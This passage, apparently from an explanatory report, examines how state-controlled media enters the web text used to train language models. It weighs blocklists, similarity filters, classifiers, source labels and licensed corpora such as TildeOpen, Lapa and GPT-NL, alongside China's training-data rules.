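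The result also depends on who labels the outlets. Maltese would lose almost as large a share as Belarusian, although Malta is a democracy in the European Union. In Arabic, up to 803,000 of the lost pages come from Qatar, where Al Jazeera is based. Al Jazeera reports on many governments besides Qatar's. The blocklist would also include Radio Free Asia, which State Media Monitor has counted as controlled only since 2025. Its Uyghur service has reported critically on China. If some of the Uyghur pages in the table come from that service, the blocklist would remove text that China also blocks.

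A narrower list would avoid much of this damage. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The paper cites investigators who believe the network exists mainly to flood the training data of language models. Whatever the network's purpose, blocking such sites would remove little of value.

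Blocklists work badly once official text has spread to other sites. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, only 12.2% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media were on known government or news sites. Blocking all those sites would remove about 378,000 of the 3.1 million matches and leave 2.7 million. It would also remove 7.64% of all Chinese documents, or 14.5 million, which is about 37 other documents for every match. The share of matches in the remaining text would be

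1.64% × (1 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.0764) ≈ 1.56%

The filter would therefore delete one Chinese document in 13 and reduce the share of state-coordinated text only from 1.64% to 1.56%. The site list includes many ordinary news outlets, so a list of state outlets alone would delete fewer documents, but it would remove fewer matches.

### Searching for official wording

A developer could find the copies by comparing every page with a collection of known official articles, as Waight and colleagues did, and then delete pages above a similarity threshold. Their threshold of 0.2 would remove all 3.1 million matches, which make up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents.

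The loss would mostly affect political subjects. For some leaders and institutions, the filter would remove up to 24% of the documents that mention them. Many of these documents also contain plain facts, such as who holds an office or when a body meets. A model trained on the remaining text might praise China's institutions less but also be less able to explain how they work.

Quotations would cause false positives. Suppose a critic's 304-word article quotes 44 consecutive words from a 104-word official statement. The article has 300 five-word sequences, the statement has 100, and they share 40. The similarity is 40 / √(300 × 100) ≈ 0.23, so the filter deletes the article. If the article were 1,004 words long and contained the same quotation, the similarity would be about 0.13 and the filter would keep it. The filter would be most likely to delete short critical articles. Waight and colleagues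 suggest that outlets outside China may spread scripted news by quoting it directly, so some of their matches could be foreign reporting.

A developer could delete only the matching passage and keep the rest of the page. That would preserve the critic's argument but remove the words the critic was answering.

Matching also misses anything outside the reference collection. Waight and colleagues say that theirs covers only some of the state's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect effects. Their training experiment suggests that these gaps matter. Random Chinese web pages made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government even after the team filtered them at a stricter threshold of 0.1. The team did not train a copy of the model on unfiltered pages, so the experiment cannot show how much the filter helped, but filtering clearly did not make the text neutral.

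A classifier can catch paraphrased propaganda because it learns general features from labelled examples. However, it has to distinguish pages that make a claim from pages that report or rebut it, and when propaganda is rare, even a small error rate can flag more harmless pages than propaganda. If 20 of 1,000 pages are propaganda, a classifier might catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 980. It would delete 49 harmless pages, nearly three for every propaganda page it removed.

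A filter's effect also depends on what its labels measure. For *Carousel of Emotions*, the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty trained a language model to detect manipulation in Telegram posts. The journalists say they looked for techniques that make the language more emotional and did not analyse the content. If such a detector were used to filter training data, it might delete an angry post by someone whose house had been bombed and keep a calm official statement denying the bombing.

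### Filters against Russian propaganda

At least two projects have filtered Russian propaganda out of their training text and described how they did it. They are TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages built by the Latvian company Tilde, and Lapa, a Ukrainian model.

Bergmanis and colleagues filtered TildeOpen's text in two stages. They first used blocklists of disinformation sites in all languages, including the Pravda network and outlets under European Union sanctions. They describe complying with the sanctions as a legal obligation. Officials choose which outlets to sanction, and those outlets can challenge the decision in court, as RT France did without success in 2022.

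The developers chose to add a second stage for Russian only, because they still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text. They used a topic model to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues justify this by pointing to Russian law. Publicly opposing the war can bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and the law also restricts what people may write about LGBT subjects. Russian text on these subjects tends to give one view because the law suppresses the others. The researchers contrast this with the text in the model's other languages, which they say comes from places where people can express a range of views.

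The argument is reasonable for Russian, but the page shares in FineWeb-2 do not support treating Russian as the only language with this problem. TildeOpen also supports Serbian, Hungarian and Turkish. Controlled outlets supply about 3% of the FineWeb-2 pages in Hungarian and Turkish and nearly 7% in Latin-script Serbian, compared with less than 1% in Russian. However, these shares do not measure censorship, and Russia's laws are harsher.

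A topic filter also cannot tell opinions apart. A Russian exile's report on the war uses much the same words as a ministry's, and both would probably be in a deleted cluster. The model would then answer questions in Russian about the war mainly from what it learned in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. They did not test the model for political bias, and they warn that its answers may still reflect Russian propaganda.

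#### Lapa

A team of about 15 people, mostly volunteers from Ukrainian and Polish universities, built the language model Lapa by further training Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In the dev.ua interview *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, project leader Yuriy Paniv explains how the team dealt with propaganda.

The team began with material from VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, which pairs propaganda claims with counterarguments. They used other language models to generate more examples, so that each claim had one factual answer and one written from the propagandist's perspective. They then developed a classifier to estimate how true or false a text is, and used it to remove text it identified as propaganda from the pretraining data. Finally, they used the claims and factual answers as examples in post-training.

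This method targets particular false claims, so it should remove fewer harmless pages than deleting whole topics would. But a classifier trained on known claims may miss new ones, and one trained on machine-written examples may partly learn the style of the models that wrote them. The method also takes a lot of computing power. Filtering and scoring the text for propaganda, grammar and other qualities took a little over two months, twice as long as planned, and Paniv says that even 64 high-end graphics processors were not enough.

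The filter covered only the 35 billion tokens the team added. Paniv says Gemma's original training text was six trillion tokens, so the filtered text is about 0.6% of Lapa's training text. Any propaganda in the rest had already influenced the model.

The team says on its website, Lapa LLM, that tests on propaganda and disinformation show the filtering to be effective, and Paniv says the same, but neither gives figures. An outside audit, *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026), had less encouraging results. It compared Gemma 3 with three models based on it: Lapa, the Russian-oriented Saiga, and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukrainian. The audit tested the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed narratives, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people" and the denial of atrocities at Bucha. The models had to divide 100% of the probability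 between two opposing positions. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model, presumably Lapa, resisted Russian disinformation least, while Saiga rejected it most strongly.

The audit shows that a model's national origin is a poor guide to its answers, but it does not show that Lapa's filter failed. Testing that would require a version of Lapa trained without the filter, because other changes could explain the result. For example, Lapa's team replaced 80,000 of Gemma's 250,000 vocabulary entries with Ukrainian ones to make the model faster in Ukrainian. The team reports no loss of quality, but if the change weakened the model's Russian, its probabilities might drift towards 50%, which would look like weak resistance. Kamińska and Klynina themselves give more weight to the corpus's composition, its language coverage and the question format than to a model's nominal culture.

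### Changing the mixture instead

Developers can also keep official text but reduce its influence. The evidence for most ways of doing this is indirect, because the experiments did not measure political answers.

Removing duplicates requires no judgement about ideology. Li and colleagues examined 3,000 state media articles that appeared more than once in English FineWeb under the same web address. In 59% of cases the copies were identical, and the rest differed only slightly, for example in headers or footers. But Li and colleagues also report that FineWeb's builders got worse models when they removed duplicates across the whole corpus than when they removed them only within each crawl.

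Whole-page methods would still miss a party slogan on a company's website. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues used a tool that marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared, and marks the whole document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. A page with three copied paragraphs out of ten could lose those three and keep the rest. This would reduce the repetition of official phrases across thousands of sites, including those not on any blocklist, but it would also remove repeated quotations from critical articles. The team used the tool to improve text quality, and no one has measured its effect on political answers.

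Source labels would keep all the text but tell the model where it came from. A developer could put the outlet's name and type of ownership at the start of each article. Suppose official articles describe local elections as fair 90% of the time and independent ones 30% of the time, and official articles make up a quarter of the total. Without labels, the model learns an average:

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30% = 45%

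With labels, a model can learn the two rates separately and use the one that fits the context. This would address the fear of Waight and colleagues that models make a government's strategic rhetoric look like objective information by separating it from its source. But labels, like blocklists, would miss most copies of official Chinese text, because those copies are on sites that nobody would label as official. The training data for the Swedish Flashback model included a forum section and thread title before each discussion, which shows that adding such labels is practical. The model's developers did not test whether the labels changed the opinions in its replies, and there seems to be no experiment with labelled state media.

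Post-training can make a model's answers agree across languages, but someone has to decide what the common answer should be. If the Chinese and English answers about a court differ, copying the English answer into Chinese also copies any slant in English journalism. In the Llama 2 experiment, post-training in Chinese instead of English reduced the effect of all three Chinese corpora, although the team had not designed it as a remedy. But Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove a particular influence after training without damaging the model.

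Adding independent or exile media would dilute the official text and restore some of the missing views. This takes a lot of text, because halving a source's share by addition alone means doubling the total. Repeating the added text reduces how much new text is needed. Bergmanis and colleagues repeat text in small languages up to about 2.5 times, a limit they chose to avoid memorisation. If a language had 100 official news pages and 300 independent ones, repeating only the independent pages 2.5 times would reduce the official share from 25% to about 12%. Feng and colleagues' experiments with partisan American text suggest that such a change could move a model's answers, but nobody has tested it with exile media. The closest evidence comes from retrieval, where giving a model articles from every country that claimed a territory made its answers more consistent across languages than giving it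 articles from one country.

Many independent publishers now block crawlers, so a developer may need to buy or request their text. In *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation invites businesses and institutions in education, science and culture to supply Ukrainian texts for a national model, which it is developing with the telecoms company Kyivstar. The Netherlands has signed agreements with news publishers.

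### A Dutch corpus built by permission

The Dutch project GPT-NL avoids most web text and requires every source to be openly licensed or come with explicit consent. In *System Architecture Document*, de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues (2025) give the project's aim as technological sovereignty, meaning that the Netherlands should be able to build its own language model. The Ministry of Economic Affairs funds the project, and the research organisation TNO leads it.

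van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, list the sources of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens that the project has released. The table groups the main ones.

| Source | Dutch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 billion | 39% |
| Other Dutch government, parliamentary and court documents | 9.1 billion | 25% |
| Foreign YouTube transcripts, translated by machine | 6.2 billion | 17% |
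| Archives and out-of-copyright library texts | 4.1 billion | 11% |
| Wikidata facts, turned into sentences | 1.3 billion | 4% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 0.04 billion | 0.1% |

Almost two thirds of the released Dutch text comes from public bodies. Unlike a controlled outlet's news, council papers and parliamentary records include the opposition's arguments, though in the language of officials and politicians. The project left out Reddit and most of Common Crawl, partly because of discriminatory and offensive content, and so lost most informal discussion among citizens.

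The rules on permission removed even more text than the concerns about content did. The team assumed that a model might legally count as an adaptation of its training text, so it excluded text under any licence that forbids adaptation or commercial use. It also excluded text under licences that require adaptations to carry the same terms, which ruled out Wikipedia. To replace some of Wikipedia's facts, the team turned entries from the Wikidata database into Dutch sentences and had a language model rewrite them.

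Strict filtering can remove most of the text from a collection of openly licensed web pages. One team's software found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages with a Creative Commons licence, but only 37 million words remained after the team accepted fewer types of licence and checked the largest sites by hand. The corpus also has little recent information about the world.

Even this careful selection brought in some outside and outdated views. About a sixth of the Dutch text comes from YouTube transcripts that were originally in English or Spanish. The archive material is at least a century old and contains a lot of harmful content, which the team kept for its historical value. The project usually repeats collections with higher risk ratings less often in training, rather than deleting them all.

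To fill the gap in recent text, GPT-NL licensed about 25 billion more Dutch tokens from a consortium of Dutch news publishers and other partners. These tokens make up about 41% of its Dutch text, which strongly suggests that licensing can work in a medium-sized language. However, licensing makes the project less open, because it will release only descriptions of these texts. Neither document reports a test of the model's political answers.

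### China's rules for training text

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and to improve its accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

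*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical thresholds. A provider must assess a source before collecting from it and may not use it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". These categories include attacks on the political system as well as pornography and fraud. After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training text, and at least 96% must pass.

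A rule that excludes any source with too much forbidden text can remove far more than that text. If it excludes a forum because 6% of the posts are forbidden, the provider also loses the other 94%. A forum with many political arguments is more likely to exceed the limit than a state newspaper, so the rule should raise the share of official text even though it does not require providers to use any.

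China also supports ready-made corpora. The Interim Measures call for public platforms that supply training data. In 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, released Chinese Corpora Internet, which contains 104 GB of safety-screened text from mainland websites that the institute considered reliable.

GPT-NL and the Chinese system both involve the state and favour trusted sources, but GPT-NL selects text mainly by permission and usefulness, while the Chinese rules add a test of political content. A Dutch publisher can refuse to take part, and another Dutch developer can build a different corpus under the general law. In China, every provider of a public service must meet the same political requirements. Outsiders can download both Chinese Corpora Internet and GPT-NL's public corpus, and developers in both countries keep other training text private. But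 GPT-NL publishes its reasons for including or excluding a source, so critics can dispute them.

### The case against filtering

Under the Chinese requirements, providers must filter with keywords, classifiers and human checks. TildeOpen's builders used keywords and Lapa's used a classifier, with political aims opposite to China's. The projects are not equivalent, since Lapa started from claims that fact-checkers had examined and no Ukrainian law makes its filter compulsory. But the same methods can serve opposing aims, so they offer no protection against misuse. What gets removed depends on who chooses the examples, and users cannot see that choice by questioning the finished model.

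Filtering can also shift from removing falsehoods to promoting a point of view. Paniv describes a filter for false claims, while Lviv Polytechnic, one of the universities behind Lapa, describes the model as "aligned with national values". A filter based on national values might remove a true report that embarrasses Ukraine, which a filter for false claims would keep.

A more practical objection is that filtering removes factual coverage. In small languages, controlled outlets may be the main source for appointments, new laws and local events, so a model trained without them may fail to answer simple questions. It may also be worse at recognising propaganda. A user who pastes in an official statement and asks what "whole-process people's democracy" means needs a model trained on text that uses the phrase.

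Supporters of filtering can reply that leaving a corpus unfiltered is also a political choice, because censors have already shaped the text. This is the best argument for TildeOpen's approach, but it supports adding text more strongly than deleting it. Deleting official reports of a protest does not restore the reports that censors removed, and a topic filter would also delete any that the censors missed.

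Developers who filter could at least let others check the results. Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* includes a model that scores text for manipulation, along with a higher-quality and a lower-quality pretraining dataset. Outsiders can use these to see which kinds of pages the model rates as manipulative and whether it misclassifies criticism of propaganda as propaganda.
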